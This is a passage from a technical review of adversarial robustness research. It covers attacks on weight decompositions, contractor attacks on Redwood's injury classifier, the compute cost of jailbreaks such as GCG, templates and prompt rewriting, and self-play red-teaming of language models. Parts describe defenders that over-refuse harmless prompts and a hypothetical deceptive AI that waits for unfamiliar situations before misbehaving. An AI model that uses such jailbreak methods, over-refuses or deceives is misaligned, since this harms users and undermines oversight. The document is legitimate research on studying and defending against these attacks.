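A part with g = 1 always keeps its full strength, one with g = 0.3 can drop to 30%, and one with g = 0 can disappear. The attacker may also remove whatever remains of each matrix after subtracting the parts. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original and altered models' predictions, which is zero when the predictions are identical. At a KL divergence of 0.69 nats, the altered model gives words sampled from the original about half their original probability, on a geometric average.

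The original model stays fixed throughout. The defender consists of the parts and the second network, and it influences what the attacker may remove. If it gave every part an importance of 1, the attacker could remove almost nothing and the loss would be close to zero. A penalty on importance discourages this, but the loss still has to be read together with the number of parts judged necessary, and Bushnaq and colleagues recommend tracking both. They note that this number usually starts high and falls during training, so the attacker has more to remove later in a run. The decomposition could therefore be improving even if the loss stays flat.

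### Random, persistent and fresh attacks

Bushnaq and colleagues use three attack operators, which differ in how they choose r.

| | Random removal | Persistent attacker | Fresh attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Training and evaluation | Training | Evaluation |
| Starting point on each batch | New random settings | Settings from the previous batch | New settings |
| Updates on each batch | None | 3 | More than in training |
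| Settings | Separate for each text and token position | Separate for each place in the batch and token position | Shared by all texts in the batch |
| KL divergence at the end | 0.24 | 0.57 | 0.93 |

Random removal draws each r independently, with all values from 0 to 1 equally likely. The earlier method in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) relied on this alone, but random effects largely cancel. For example, if 10,000 unnecessary parts each change a word's score by 0.01, half of them raising it and half lowering it, random settings typically shift the score by about 0.3. An attacker that removes all the parts that lower the score and keeps the others shifts it by 50.

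The persistent attacker follows the gradient to settings that raise the loss. It performs these steps on each batch of 64 texts:

1. Load the settings left over from the previous batch.
2. Update them twice in the direction that increases the loss, keeping every setting between 0 and 1.
3. Compute the loss that trains the decomposition, and use the same computation for a third update of the settings.
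4. Save the settings for the next batch, which has new texts.

Each update moves a setting by roughly 0.01, so going from keeping a part to removing it takes about 100 updates, or 33 batches. This slowness helps because the settings that last are likely to do damage on many different texts. Three updates per batch also take much less computation than a full search from scratch.

The persistent attacker could get stuck at a low peak in the loss during training. Suppose the loss varies with one setting, r, and peaks at 0.6 when r = 0.2 and at 3 when r = 0.9. An attacker at 0.2 stays there because any small move lowers the loss. Training then lowers this peak from 0.6 to 0.3 and leaves the other unchanged. The logged loss halves, but the decomposition is as easy to break as before. Bushnaq and colleagues describe this as a hypothetical problem that could make the adversarial loss useless.

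They check for this with a fresh attacker, which makes more updates and starts with new settings on every evaluation batch, so it has no history that training could have exploited. As a rule of thumb, they choose a number of updates and a learning rate whose product is about 2. With 20 updates, each can move a setting by up to about 0.1, so all 20 together can move it across its whole range. They call the fresh attacker's loss the most important measure of a decomposition's quality.

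### Losses under the three attacks

The loss under the fresh attacker was almost four times the loss under random removal, so a developer who evaluated with random removal alone would have had a much better opinion of the decomposition. It looks better still on ordinary prediction of new text, where the cross-entropy loss was 2.84 under random removal, compared with 2.71 for the original model. Even that gap is larger than it seems, because the original model had already reached 2.84 after about 27% of its training.

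To test the effect of adversarial training, Bushnaq and colleagues trained another decomposition with the same configuration but no adversarial loss. In that decomposition, adversarial settings could do more damage than random ones. Adding the adversarial loss greatly improved the results at small values of r, where most of the supposedly unnecessary weight is gone, probably because random removal almost never tests this case. The average of 10,000 independent settings nearly always lies between 0.49 and 0.51. Training on random removals therefore covers many combinations, but almost all of them remove about half of the available weight.

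The results also depend heavily on how long the fresh attacker searches. Bushnaq and colleagues gave it different numbers of updates on a batch of 128 texts:

| Updates | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

Bushnaq and colleagues report a divergence of about 67.2 when they remove all the weight matrices from the original model. The longest attack produced 60% of that divergence, even though it could remove only what the second network had marked as unnecessary. Going from 80 to 160 updates raised the loss more than sixfold, so the search was far from finished at 80. The loss of 0.93 therefore describes the decomposition under a short attack and is far below the worst case.

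### Six parts or 150 for one prediction

The difference between random and adversarial training is easiest to see in a single prediction. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues froze the parts and searched for the smallest set that would keep this prediction likely. They ran the search under three different rules for removing the rest, and tested the results under several:

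| Removal during the search | Parts kept | "Her" with the rest removed entirely | "Her" under random removal | "Her" under adversarial removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the rest at once | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| Random | 14 | – | – | below 0.0005 |
| Random and adversarial | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

Four of the six parts carry the information that a princess is female to the next word, and the other two detect a verb that a pronoun might follow. This explanation is neat, but the six parts give "her" a higher probability than the whole model does, which is a warning sign. The whole model also contains computations that favour other words, and parts that suppress those computations. The search that found the six parts removed both. If an attacker restores the competing computations without the parts that suppress them, the probability of "her" falls almost to zero.

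The 14 parts found by training the search on random removal failed just as badly. The set of 150 held up much better, but the attacker still lowered the probability from 0.999 to 0.443, so even this set misses some of the relevant computation. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that many published explanations of this type have the same weakness, because they were never tested against adversarial removals. The paper shows the pattern for only a few prompts, but a six-part explanation for "The prince lost his crown" also failed under attack.

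### The gap between the persistent and fresh attackers

At the end of training, the fresh attacker's loss was 0.35 higher than the persistent attacker's. This could mean that the persistent attacker was trapped, but the two attacks differ in other ways. The fresh attacker makes more updates. In training, the persistent attack affects only a random selection of the 24 matrices at each step, and Bushnaq and colleagues describe no such restriction for the fresh attack. However, the fresh attacker shares settings across the batch, which should make it weaker. Unfamiliar text probably explains little of the gap, since the loss under random removal was almost the same on training text (0.242) and evaluation text (0.238).

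A fairer comparison would give both attackers the same texts, matrices and sharing rule. Changes in the gap during a run are still informative without this, because each attack's rules stay the same. The published loss tables cover only the end of training, so the following histories use invented numbers. They assume that the number of parts judged necessary doesn't change.

| Persistent attacker's loss | Fresh attacker's loss | Gap | Likely explanation |
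|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 to 0.30 | 0.90 to 0.90 | Widens | The decomposition has adapted to the persistent attacker, or the attacker is trapped |
| 0.60 to 0.85 | 0.90 to 0.90 | Narrows | The persistent attacker has become better at finding damaging removals |
| 0.60 to 0.30 | 0.90 to 0.35 | Narrows | The decomposition has improved against both attackers, or both searches have started to fail |

A widening gap is a reason to restart the persistent attacker or give it more updates. A narrowing gap is harder to interpret without the two losses. In the second history, the training loss rises because training has become more demanding, while the decomposition is no weaker than before.

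Even a gap of zero would not put an upper bound on the worst-case loss, because both attackers' losses are only lower bounds on it. If the persistent attacker had reached a loss of 0.80 on the batch where the fresh attacker reached 0.83 after 20 updates, the gap would have been only 0.03. But 320 updates produced a loss of 40.22 on the same decomposition.

Both attackers also follow the gradient of the same kind of loss, so a misleading gradient could defeat both, as it can with one-step attacks on images. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest directing the search towards combinations of parts that the model needs for other texts in the batch. A simple version, without gradients, would keep the parts judged necessary for either of two texts, remove everything else, and check the output on both. If the check fails, the explanations of the two texts cannot be combined into a broader account of the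 model, and making such combinations possible is the main reason for demanding robustness.

### How much robustness an explanation needs

Driving the worst-case loss to zero may not be the right goal. In the example with 10,000 tiny effects, the parts barely affect the model's ordinary behaviour, but a perfect attacker can combine them to overwhelm the output. Treating all of them as necessary would make the explanation useless. Bushnaq and colleagues propose instead that a decomposition should withstand the removals people are likely to make when they study or edit the model. Someone who removes a model's knowledge of biology, for example, would want its behaviour on other subjects to stay the same.

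This is why the fresh attacker has to use the same settings for every text in a batch, which makes it harder to exploit noise in one text and favours flaws that affect many. The loss of 40.22 came from an attack on 128 texts under this rule, so noise in a single text can't fully explain it. Applying the same settings to new texts would show how much of the damage carries over. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know exactly how much robustness is enough, but they expect future decompositions can be substantially more robust.

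An explanation can also be incomplete even when its adversarial loss is low. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) applied the method to only the parts of the same model that process CSS, the code that sets the appearance of web pages. They switched on the persistent attacker after the first 20% of training and reached an adversarial KL divergence of 0.45, using about 7% of the computation needed for the full decomposition. But if a model has two mechanisms that do the same job, a decomposition can keep one and treat the other as unnecessary, and an attacker can't increase the loss by removing the second.

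Vigouroux and Sharkey tested for this with a toy model that they had forced to learn one copying task twice, in separate layers. Their decomposition missed many of the duplicate parts. They then looked for the same problem in the CSS decomposition by removing one part at a time, both from the full model and from the smaller set of parts judged necessary. Some removals did little harm to the full model but clearly damaged the smaller set, which suggests the full model had a backup that the decomposition left out. A stronger attacker would not necessarily find these omissions, because the loss measures changes in the output and the backup keeps the output the same.

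## A text classifier attacked by paid contractors

The attackers described so far were algorithms, and a computer could check whether each attack had worked. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, studied a task where only a person could reliably judge the text. They paid contractors to attack a text classifier, trained it on the attacks, and measured its robustness by how long the contractors took to find another failure.

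### The task and the three rounds of attack

The system continued fan-fiction stories. A language model read three sentences and wrote a fourth, and a classifier estimated the probability that somebody was injured in the new sentence. If the estimate was too high, the system rejected the sentence and the language model tried again, up to 100 times. Injuries included illness, death and anything at least as bad as a bruise or a cut. The team used injuries as a stand-in for catastrophic behaviour by a future AI system. Surge AI, a company that supplied contractors, described the goal as 99.999% reliability.

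The baseline classifier trained on 166,210 labelled snippets, each consisting of three sentences and a continuation. Three rounds of attack and retraining followed:

1. Contractors wrote snippets that contained an injury but that the classifier scored below 5%. They could see the score, so they knew when they were getting closer. This round added 1,492 training snippets.
2. GPT-3, a language model, paraphrased the snippets from the first round. The team kept the paraphrases that the classifier considered safe, and people checked whether they still contained an injury. This added 12,514.
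3. Contractors used a search tool to rewrite snippets until the score fell below 5%. This added 4,904.

After each round, the team removed one ordinary snippet for every snippet it had added, so extra data could not explain any improvement in later classifiers.

The tool used the classifier's gradient to find and highlight the words that most influenced the score. When a contractor clicked on a word, the tool listed replacements from another language model, starting with those that lowered the score most. The contractor chose one that kept the injury, so that the result still counted as a failure, and repeated the process. Ziegler and colleagues also tried to train a language model to do the whole job, but its examples were too similar to each other and often were not the kind of failure they wanted. Developers have since built automated attackers such as GPT-Red.

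### Failure rates too low to compare

The obvious way to measure progress would have been to count the injuries that each classifier missed in ordinary text. Ziegler and colleagues had people label 100,033 new snippets, of which 2,447 contained an injury. They also estimated how often an injury would get through when the classifier filtered the story generator:

| Classifier | Injuries missed, of 2,447 | Failures per 100,000 filtered sentences (95% interval) |
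|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 | 3.0 (0–7.0) |
| With hand-written attacks | 3 | 4.9 (0–10.0) |
| With paraphrases as well | 2 | 3.4 (0–8.0) |
| With tool-assisted rewrites as well | 2 | 2.2 (0–5.6) |

The baseline was already this reliable because the filter was very strict, rejecting anything that scored above about 0.2%, including around a quarter of the harmless snippets. This hardly affected the stories, since plenty of other sentences remained. Raters preferred the final classifier's filtered sentences to unfiltered ones 49.4% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

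Differences of one missed injury are almost meaningless, because a classifier that misses two on average in a test of this size will miss none about 14% of the time and four or more another 14%. A much larger test set would have helped, but people had to label every snippet at least twice. The team estimated that finding one failure through random sampling would have cost about $10,000 in labelling, while a contractor with the tool could find one for about $8. The two kinds of failure differ, however, because contractors could write sentences that the story generator would probably never produce.

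In the 2022 podcast interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (AXRP), Ziegler connected the two measures to different ways a deceptive AI system might fail. It might misbehave at random, so rarely that nobody sees it during training. A very low failure rate on ordinary inputs would help rule that out. Or it might wait to misbehave until it meets a situation unlike any in training, and attacks are a way to search for such situations.

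### Minutes per failure

For the final test, contractors used the tool against all four classifiers over 14 days. Ziegler and colleagues assigned each contractor a classifier at random each day, without revealing which it was. Rewrites now had to score below the strict threshold of about 0.2%, but contractors saw rescaled scores, with the target still shown as 5%. Other contractors checked that each rewrite contained an injury. The team divided the total time spent on each classifier by the number of successful rewrites against it. The test produced 1,584 labelled rewrites, 84% of which contained an injury.

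A smaller experiment measured the time without the tool for the first and last classifiers. The average times per failure, with 95% intervals, were:

| | Baseline classifier | After all three rounds | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the tool | 13 minutes (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) | 2 times |
| Without the tool | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) | 2.2 times (1.5–3.5) |

The increase is clear in both rows, but the 44-minute figure is uncertain. Its interval is as wide as we would expect from only about 26 failures, if failures turned up at a constant average rate.

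Ziegler and colleagues also tested every classifier on the rewrites made against each of the others. This produces a cross-play table that uses saved attacks instead of saved attackers. The final classifier caught most of the rewrites that had fooled earlier ones, so it had not lost its resistance to old attacks. The rewrites that fooled the final classifier worked almost as well against the earlier ones, which suggests that its remaining weaknesses were mostly old ones that training had not fixed.

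The failures also seemed to become milder, which minutes per failure does not measure. One researcher rated how serious and obvious the injury was in ten rewrites per classifier, without knowing which classifier each had fooled. The ratings were somewhat lower for the later classifiers. In the worst of the ten rewrites that fooled the baseline, a character has lost a hand. In the worst of the ten that fooled the final classifier, a dead woman sees her father beside her in the afterlife, which implies that he has died too.

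### The team's second thoughts

In the interview, Ziegler called the results "a little bit disappointing". *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022), which Ziegler posted under the name dmz, said that the team's original announcement had been too positive and that the project had fallen well short of a system that never let an injury through. The team did not regard the result as proof that the approach fails, because poor training choices could explain it.

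After the team finished the paper, one member used the tool to write a sentence in which a character's eyes explode and he dies. The final classifier gave it a 0.10% probability of containing an injury, low enough to pass the filter. The attack took about 40 minutes, but this was a single attempt by someone who knew the system well, so the time can't be compared directly with the contractors' average of 26 minutes. It does show that at least one severe failure remained, even though the failures in the contractors' sample were mild. The contractors had been told to get the score as low as possible while keeping an injury, which encouraged borderline cases.

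The post also suggests that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to recognise the style of the contractors' rewrites. If so, it had become more likely to flag text that looked edited, without getting much better at recognising injuries. The team had updated the classifier only once while collecting the tool-assisted attacks, so contractors could keep using the same few tricks. The post recommends retraining after each of many small batches, which would force contractors to look for new tricks.

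### What else changes the time

The time to find a failure depends on the attacker as well as the defender. The tool cut the time against the baseline from 20 minutes to 13. If the team had introduced it between the two tests, training would have appeared to raise the time from 20 minutes to 26, an increase of only 30%. If the team had instead withdrawn the tool between the tests, the time would have appeared to more than triple, from 13 minutes to 44.

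The mix of contractors also affects the average time to find a failure. If one contractor finds a failure every 10 minutes, another finds one every 40, and both work for 400 minutes, they find 50 failures, or one every 16 minutes. If the slower one works three times as long as the faster one, the average rises to about 23 minutes even though the classifier hasn't changed. Redwood's random assignment reduced this problem, because every contractor spent at least three days on each classifier. Practice and tiredness over the two weeks should also have affected all four classifiers about equally because of the random assignment.

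Random assignment doesn't separate finding a trick from reusing it. If a contractor needs three hours to discover a weakness and can then exploit it every ten minutes, an eight-hour day yields 31 failures, or about one every 15 minutes, even though the first took three hours. The average time per failure helps estimate how quickly an attacker who already knows a trick can cause failures, while the time to first failure helps estimate how long an attacker needs to find one. A developer should record both and group the failures by the trick that produced them.

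Then there are the attempts that fail. If a contractor stops after an hour without success, the time to a failure is unknown except that it is more than an hour. Statisticians call this a censored observation. Leaving such attempts out can hide all of the progress, as in this invented example with ten one-hour sessions against each of two classifiers:

| | Earlier classifier | Later classifier |
|---|---|---|
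| Times of the successful sessions, in minutes | 5, 10, 15, 20, 30, 40 | 10, 20, 30 |
| Sessions that ended at 60 minutes without a failure | 4 | 7 |
| Average of the successful sessions | 20 | 20 |
| Average when the others count as 60 | 36 | 48 |
| Total time divided by failures found | 60 | 160 |

The average of the successful sessions doesn't change at all, though half as many sessions succeeded. Counting the others as 60 minutes is still too low, because none of those contractors had found anything by then. The last row, which uses Redwood's method, is the standard estimate when failures turn up at a constant rate:

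$$\hat{T} = \frac{\text{total time of all sessions}}{\text{number of failures found}}$$

The estimates are rough because there were so few failures. The 95% intervals run from about 28 to 163 minutes for the earlier classifier and from 55 to 776 minutes for the later one, so these sessions don't prove that the classifier improved. The estimates also assume that contractors find failures at a constant rate. If the later classifier has only a few weaknesses, all easy to find, a contractor who has found nothing after an hour may never succeed, and the estimate of 160 minutes is too low.

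If the contractors had found no failures in any of the ten sessions, the formula would give no finite average time to find one. But ten hours without a failure would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with an average as low as 200 minutes.

### Counting computation instead of minutes

Algorithms don't get tired or learn between sessions, so their effort is easier to compare than people's. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) measured both attackers' and defenders' effort in computation. In most of their experiments, they turned language models into classifiers, such as spam filters, which made it clear when an attack had succeeded. The main attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), adds ten tokens to the end of a text and uses the model's gradient to improve them step by step.

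In each round of adversarial training, the researchers attacked the current model, added 200 attacked texts to a pool, and trained on 1,000 texts drawn from the pool and the original data. An attack of fixed strength soon rarely succeeded, so they increased the number of attack steps from 8 to 64 during training. This kept the attacks useful for training, but success rates from different rounds were no longer comparable. They therefore saved a checkpoint after every round and tested the checkpoints separately.

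The attack's success rate ρ rose smoothly with the attacker's computation κ, and they fitted it with the formula

$$\log_{10}\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} = a\,\log_{10}\kappa + b$$

where a and b depend on the model and the task. If a = 1, doubling the computation doubles the odds of success, which takes a success rate of 2% to about 3.9%. A curve like this is more useful than a success rate at a single budget, because it shows how much an attacker would gain by continuing.

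Howe and colleagues plotted the computation an attacker needs for a 2% success rate against the computation the defender has used for adversarial training, with logarithmic axes and a separate curve for each model size. On a curve with slope s, multiplying the defender's computation by k multiplies the computation the attacker needs by $k^s$. If the defender doubled its computation, the attacker would have to double its own at a slope of 1, but would need only 41% more at an illustrative slope of 0.5.

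The slope was below 1 for every model size Howe and colleagues studied. If both sides double their computation and the model stays the same size, the attacker gains. But the curves shifted in the defender's favour as models grew, and Howe and colleagues conclude that attacks could eventually require more computation than defence if this continues. They are extrapolating from models of up to about 12 billion parameters. They also compare the computation needed to attack a single text with the computation needed for training that protects the model on every text, so the slopes are easier to interpret than the absolute amounts.

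Larger models needed fewer rounds of training to reach a given level of robustness, but more computation in total. After training on attacks that added tokens at the end of the text, larger models were also more robust to attacks that inserted them shortly before the end. That training didn't reliably protect models of any size when the tokens came at the beginning, so a measurement of how much effort an attack takes applies only to the kind of attack measured.

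Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, compared the costs of different jailbreaks. They measured the average computation at which an attack had succeeded on at least half of a set of harmful requests, with at most ten steps per request. The table gives some results for two sizes of the Qwen2.5 model, in trillions of operations:

| Attack | 0.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters | Success on the larger model within ten steps |
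|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 20.0 | 399.7 | 73% |
| Another language model rewrites the prompt | 15.5 | 38.9 | 97% |
| Ready-made jailbreak templates | 8.2 | 22.8 | 94% |

A test using only GCG would suggest that the larger model takes twenty times as much computation to break as the smaller one. An attacker with a list of templates would need less than three times as much. Little of even the twentyfold increase comes from better resistance, because each step takes about fourteen times as much computation on a model with fourteen times as many parameters. Howe and colleagues correct for this in many of their comparisons by expressing the attacker's computation as a share of the computation used to pretrain the model.

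Training can also raise the cost of some attacks while lowering the cost of others. A version of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with extra safety training was harder to break with templates (a cost of 24.5, against 21.2 for the original) and with rewritten prompts (44.8 against 31.3). GCG never reached 50% success against the original model, but reached it against the safety-trained version at a cost of 189.0. Ehghaghi and colleagues record the cost as infinite when an attack doesn't reach 50%. This is another case of censoring, so "more than ten steps" would be more accurate. Ten steps is a short search for GCG, which Howe and colleagues ran for up to 128 steps.

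### Is progress on language models harder to track?

Measuring these costs requires agreement about what counts as a failure. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that such agreement has become much harder to reach. Attacks on image classifiers have a clear aim and limit, and researchers can usually find strong ones using gradients. But "harmful" text has no formal definition, and an attacker may write anything. Many researchers use a language model to judge the results, but the attack may fool that model too. Companies also update their models without notice, so a later test may be of a different system.

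Redwood's project supports the point about definitions. It covered one fairly simple kind of harm and had written rules, yet pairs of labellers disagreed on 10.2% of the adversarial snippets, compared with 0.4% of ordinary ones. Attackers look for cases near the boundary between harmful and harmless, so a vague definition causes the most trouble in adversarial examples, which are the ones that matter most.

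Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, add that researchers have lost a way to catch faulty tests. On images, an attack without limits should always succeed, so a failure means the test is faulty. Automated attacks on language models often failed even without limits, so a failure no longer showed that something was wrong with the test. Both papers also report that skilled people were still better than algorithms at finding jailbreaks. That part of the argument has since weakened, at least for prompt injection, where the attacker that Chen and colleagues trained nearly always broke an earlier defence.

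Rando and colleagues discuss several objections to their argument. One is that preventing jailbreaks may be simpler than classifying images correctly, because some outputs are unacceptable in any context. They answer that an attacker can split a forbidden request into harmless-looking questions. Another objection is that researchers have chosen to work on real security problems and could choose narrower ones. Rando and colleagues favour narrower problems too, as do Schwinn and colleagues, who propose testing each kind of harm separately.

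The most direct reply is that newer models are visibly harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true on average, but say that the worst case has barely improved. Researchers could help settle the question by keeping old models and measuring how much effort the same attackers need to break old and new ones, given the same task, judge and budget. Developers can do this with their own checkpoints, but outsiders usually can't once a company has replaced the model.

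## One language model as both attacker and defender

Language models can write attacks as well as respond to them, so a developer can train one model to do both. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for this called Self-RedTeam. It needs no second model, and in principle the attacker improves along with the defender. But the two roles share one set of weights, so every update changes both.

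The paper has a 2025 version and a version for the 2026 ICML conference, and their figures differ slightly. On one benchmark, for example, attack success against the same type of model is 24.7% in the 2025 version and 27.2% in the ICML version. The figures below are from the ICML version unless stated otherwise.

### Roles and rewards

Each round of the game has four steps:

1. The model gets a seed prompt and an instruction to rewrite it as an attacker. If the seed is harmful, the rewrite should disguise its aim. If it is harmless, the rewrite should look suspicious but stay harmless.
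2. The same model gets the rewritten prompt and responds as the defender. Each role reasons privately first, and the other role sees only the final text.
3. A judge model, WildGuard, decides whether the prompt was harmful, whether the response was harmful, and whether the response was a refusal.
4. The training algorithm turns these labels into rewards for both roles and updates the shared weights.

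The defender gains h for a harmless response and loses h for a harmful one. It also gains f for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a harmless one, and loses f for answering a harmful prompt or refusing a harmless one. The attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's.

| Prompt | Response | Defender's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | h + f |
| Harmful | Harmless answer | h − f |
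| Harmful | Harmful answer | −h − f |
| Harmless | Harmless answer | h + f |
| Harmless | Refusal | h − f |
| Harmless | Harmful answer | f − h |

The refusal term also lets an attacker win by making a harmless prompt look so suspicious that the defender refuses it. Both roles get a small extra reward for using the right format, and the attacker gets another for not changing whether a seed prompt is harmful.

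Liu and colleagues used 26,000 seed prompts, half of them harmful, and sent half of each kind to the defender without a rewrite. Each role learns only from the text it wrote, and the algorithm rescales each role's rewards separately. A run takes 200 updates, or two to four hours on four graphics processors. The model can also train on ordinary conversations to preserve its general quality.

### The safety theorem

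Liu and colleagues prove that the defender is safe if training reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing strategy alone. The proof uses a simpler reward r, which is −1 for an unsafe response, 0 for a refusal, and between 0 and 1 for any other safe response. Let V* be the defender's average reward at equilibrium and D*(y) its response to a prompt y. Then, for every y,

$$0 \;\le\; V^* \;\le\; r\big(y, D^*(y)\big)$$

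The left inequality holds because the defender could refuse everything and earn 0. The right one holds because the attacker could send y every time, and would if that pushed the average below V*. Therefore no response has a negative reward, so none is unsafe.

The result covers even prompts the attacker never sends. But "safe" means safe according to the judge, and Liu and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't guarantee that training reaches an equilibrium. The proof also assumes the defender gives one fixed response to each prompt, whereas language models usually sample their responses. With sampling, the inequality limits only the average reward for each prompt. A defender could respond unsafely to some prompt half the time and still average zero if its other responses to that prompt earned 1.

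### Training curves and the variety of attacks

During self-play, the defender did badly at first and then improved until nearly all its responses were harmless, while the attacker's success declined. Liu and colleagues compared this with training only one role. A defender trained on a fixed set of attacks was clearly worse than the self-play defender on new attacks, as the benchmark results below show. It had scored better during training, when it quickly reached near-perfect harmlessness and refused correctly more often.

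The attacker that trained alone, against a fixed defender, kept a high success rate. But only about 60% of its rewrites stayed faithful to the seed request, so some of its success came from changing the request.

The self-play attacker's prompts were 17.8% more varied in meaning than those of the attacker that trained alone. Liu and colleagues also had GPT-4o sort the attacks into 35 tactics. The attacker that trained alone used a single tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, while no tactic made up more than 30% of the self-play attacks. A changing opponent cannot fully explain this variety, because self-play without private reasoning produced the least varied attacks of all.

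The self-play attacks were harder for the original model to predict, with a perplexity of 24.74 compared with 8.62, which Liu and colleagues take as another sign of novelty. But odd wording also raises perplexity. In an example from the 2025 version, the attacker turned a question about the rise of the Khmer Rouge into one about a "cryptic prophecy".

### Benchmark results

The table shows results for Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters on fixed benchmarks, where every defender faces the same attacks. The first four columns of figures give the percentage of jailbreak prompts that drew a harmful response. The last gives the percentage of ordinary answers that a judge preferred to those of a reference model.

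| Training | WildGuardTest | WildJailbreak | DAN | HarmBench | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9 | 74.2 | 21.7 | 13.1 | 36.9 |
| Defender only | 9.4 | 51.4 | 12.2 | 8.3 | 22.5 |
| Self-play | 5.4 | 27.2 | 4.0 | 4.6 | 21.0 |
| Defender only, plus conversations | 12.2 | 50.5 | 10.4 | 8.4 | 35.5 |
| Self-play, plus conversations | 8.0 | 37.2 | 10.6 | 6.4 | 38.1 |

Self-play beat defender-only training on all four benchmarks, but answer quality fell sharply. Adding conversations restored quality but made the model somewhat less robust, and self-play no longer had an advantage on DAN, a set of role-play jailbreaks.

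The paper's headline claim is that safety improved by up to 95%. The largest relative improvements were on plain harmful requests, which the models already refused most of the time before training. Against Llama 3.1, for example, the success rate of these requests fell from 6.3% to 0.3%. Attacks that adapt to the defender are harder to stop. PAIR, which refines a prompt over several attempts, succeeded against the 14-billion-parameter model 21.8% of the time before training and 10.8% after. X-Teaming, which spreads an attack over a conversation, succeeded 76% of the time before training and 66% after.

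### Two equilibria with the same score

In *The Attacker in the Mirror*, La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) object that the theorem's equilibria include useless defenders. Suppose the attacker sends only malicious prompts, for which no response scores higher than a refusal. A defender that refuses everything then has no reason to change. The attacker has no reason to change either, since the defender would refuse any other prompt too.

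The same attacker is also in equilibrium with a perfect defender, which handles malicious prompts safely and answers all others helpfully. The average reward is zero with either defender, because the two differ only on prompts that the attacker doesn't send. Convergence therefore cannot show whether training has produced the perfect defender, but a test on harmless prompts can.

This objection applies to the theorem's simplified reward and is weaker against the rewards that Liu and colleagues used in training. Under those rewards, the defender earns h − f for refusing a harmless prompt and h + f for answering it. If the defender refused everything, the attacker would do best to send harmless prompts, and the defender would then gain by answering them. Refusing everything is therefore not an equilibrium under these rewards if the judge is accurate and the attacker is free to send harmless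 prompts.

Training can still produce a defender that refuses too much. Without private reasoning, the self-play version of Llama 3.1 answered 52.8% of harmless prompts that resembled jailbreaks, compared with 98.4% before training. The version trained with the full method answered 93.6%.

A stricter kind of equilibrium avoids the problem in theory. *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the defender must give the best possible response to every possible prompt, including those the attacker never sends. This rules out refusing a prompt when a helpful answer would earn a higher reward. It also rules out unsafe sampled responses, because a defender that sometimes responded unsafely could always do better by refusing. The stricter definition is a better target, but no training run can check every prompt, so it doesn't help anyone tell whether a model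 has reached it.

### The argument about shared gradients

La Malfa and colleagues also argue that sharing weights weakens the attacker, because the two roles pull the same weights in opposite directions. Their argument needs some care. Let d be the gradient of the defender's average reward through the text the defender writes, and a the gradient of that same reward through the text the attacker writes. The full gradients of the two objectives are

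$$\nabla J_D = a + d, \qquad \nabla J_A = -(a + d)$$

These cancel exactly, so a model that followed both would never change. Self-RedTeam does change the model, because each role learns only from its own text. Ignoring reward rescaling and other details, the update is η(d − a), where η is the step size. La Malfa and colleagues also arrive at this expression, but present it as the sum of the full gradients.

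They then calculate how a defender update affects the attacker's score, and find that the effect depends on whether the two gradients point the same way. But the full gradients always point in exactly opposite directions, so the calculation shows only that the attacker's score falls when the defender improves. This is true of any zero-sum game, even if the players have separate weights.

Sharing can still do harm, and comparing the model before and after a small update shows how:

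| Match | Quantity | With shared weights | With separate weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| New defender against old attacker | Defender's gain | η(‖d‖² − a·d) | η‖d‖² |
| New attacker against old defender | Attacker's gain | η(‖a‖² − a·d) | η‖a‖² |
| New defender against new attacker | Change in defender's reward | η(‖d‖² − ‖a‖²) | η(‖d‖² − ‖a‖²) |

The overlap a·d measures how much the roles interfere. Each role undoes part of what the other has learned if the overlap is positive, and they help each other if it is negative. If ‖a‖² and ‖d‖² are both 1, each role gains η per update with an overlap of 0, but only 0.1η with an overlap of 0.9. The last row is zero in both cases, so only matches against old checkpoints would show the difference.

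The size and sign of the overlap have to be measured. The overlap could be small, because the two roles work under different instructions. Wen and colleagues call the conflict inevitable, but neither they nor La Malfa and colleagues report measuring it.

The most direct sign of interference comes from the 2025 version of the Self-RedTeam paper. In only one of eight checkpoints, the attacker had started refusing to write attacks, although refusing earns it no reward. The model came from a version of Llama with its refusals removed, so it had probably relearned them as a defender. Liu and colleagues also suspect that the shared weights caused this, but describe it as a possible safety benefit.

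### Separate adapters for the two roles

La Malfa and colleagues propose Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play, a method that freezes the original model and trains two small sets of extra weights, called adapters, one for the attacker and one for the defender. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the adapters add about 2% more parameters, and training takes five hours on three graphics processors. The method uses the same prompts and judge as Self-RedTeam.

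They tested the attackers on 100 harmful requests, first against the original model and then against the other method's defender. GPT-5.4 judged whether each attack succeeded.

| Attacker | Defender | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate adapters | Original model | 35% | 24% |
| Self-RedTeam | Original model | 18% | 9% |
| Separate adapters | Self-RedTeam | 17% | 18% |
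| Self-RedTeam | Separate adapters | 6% | 6% |

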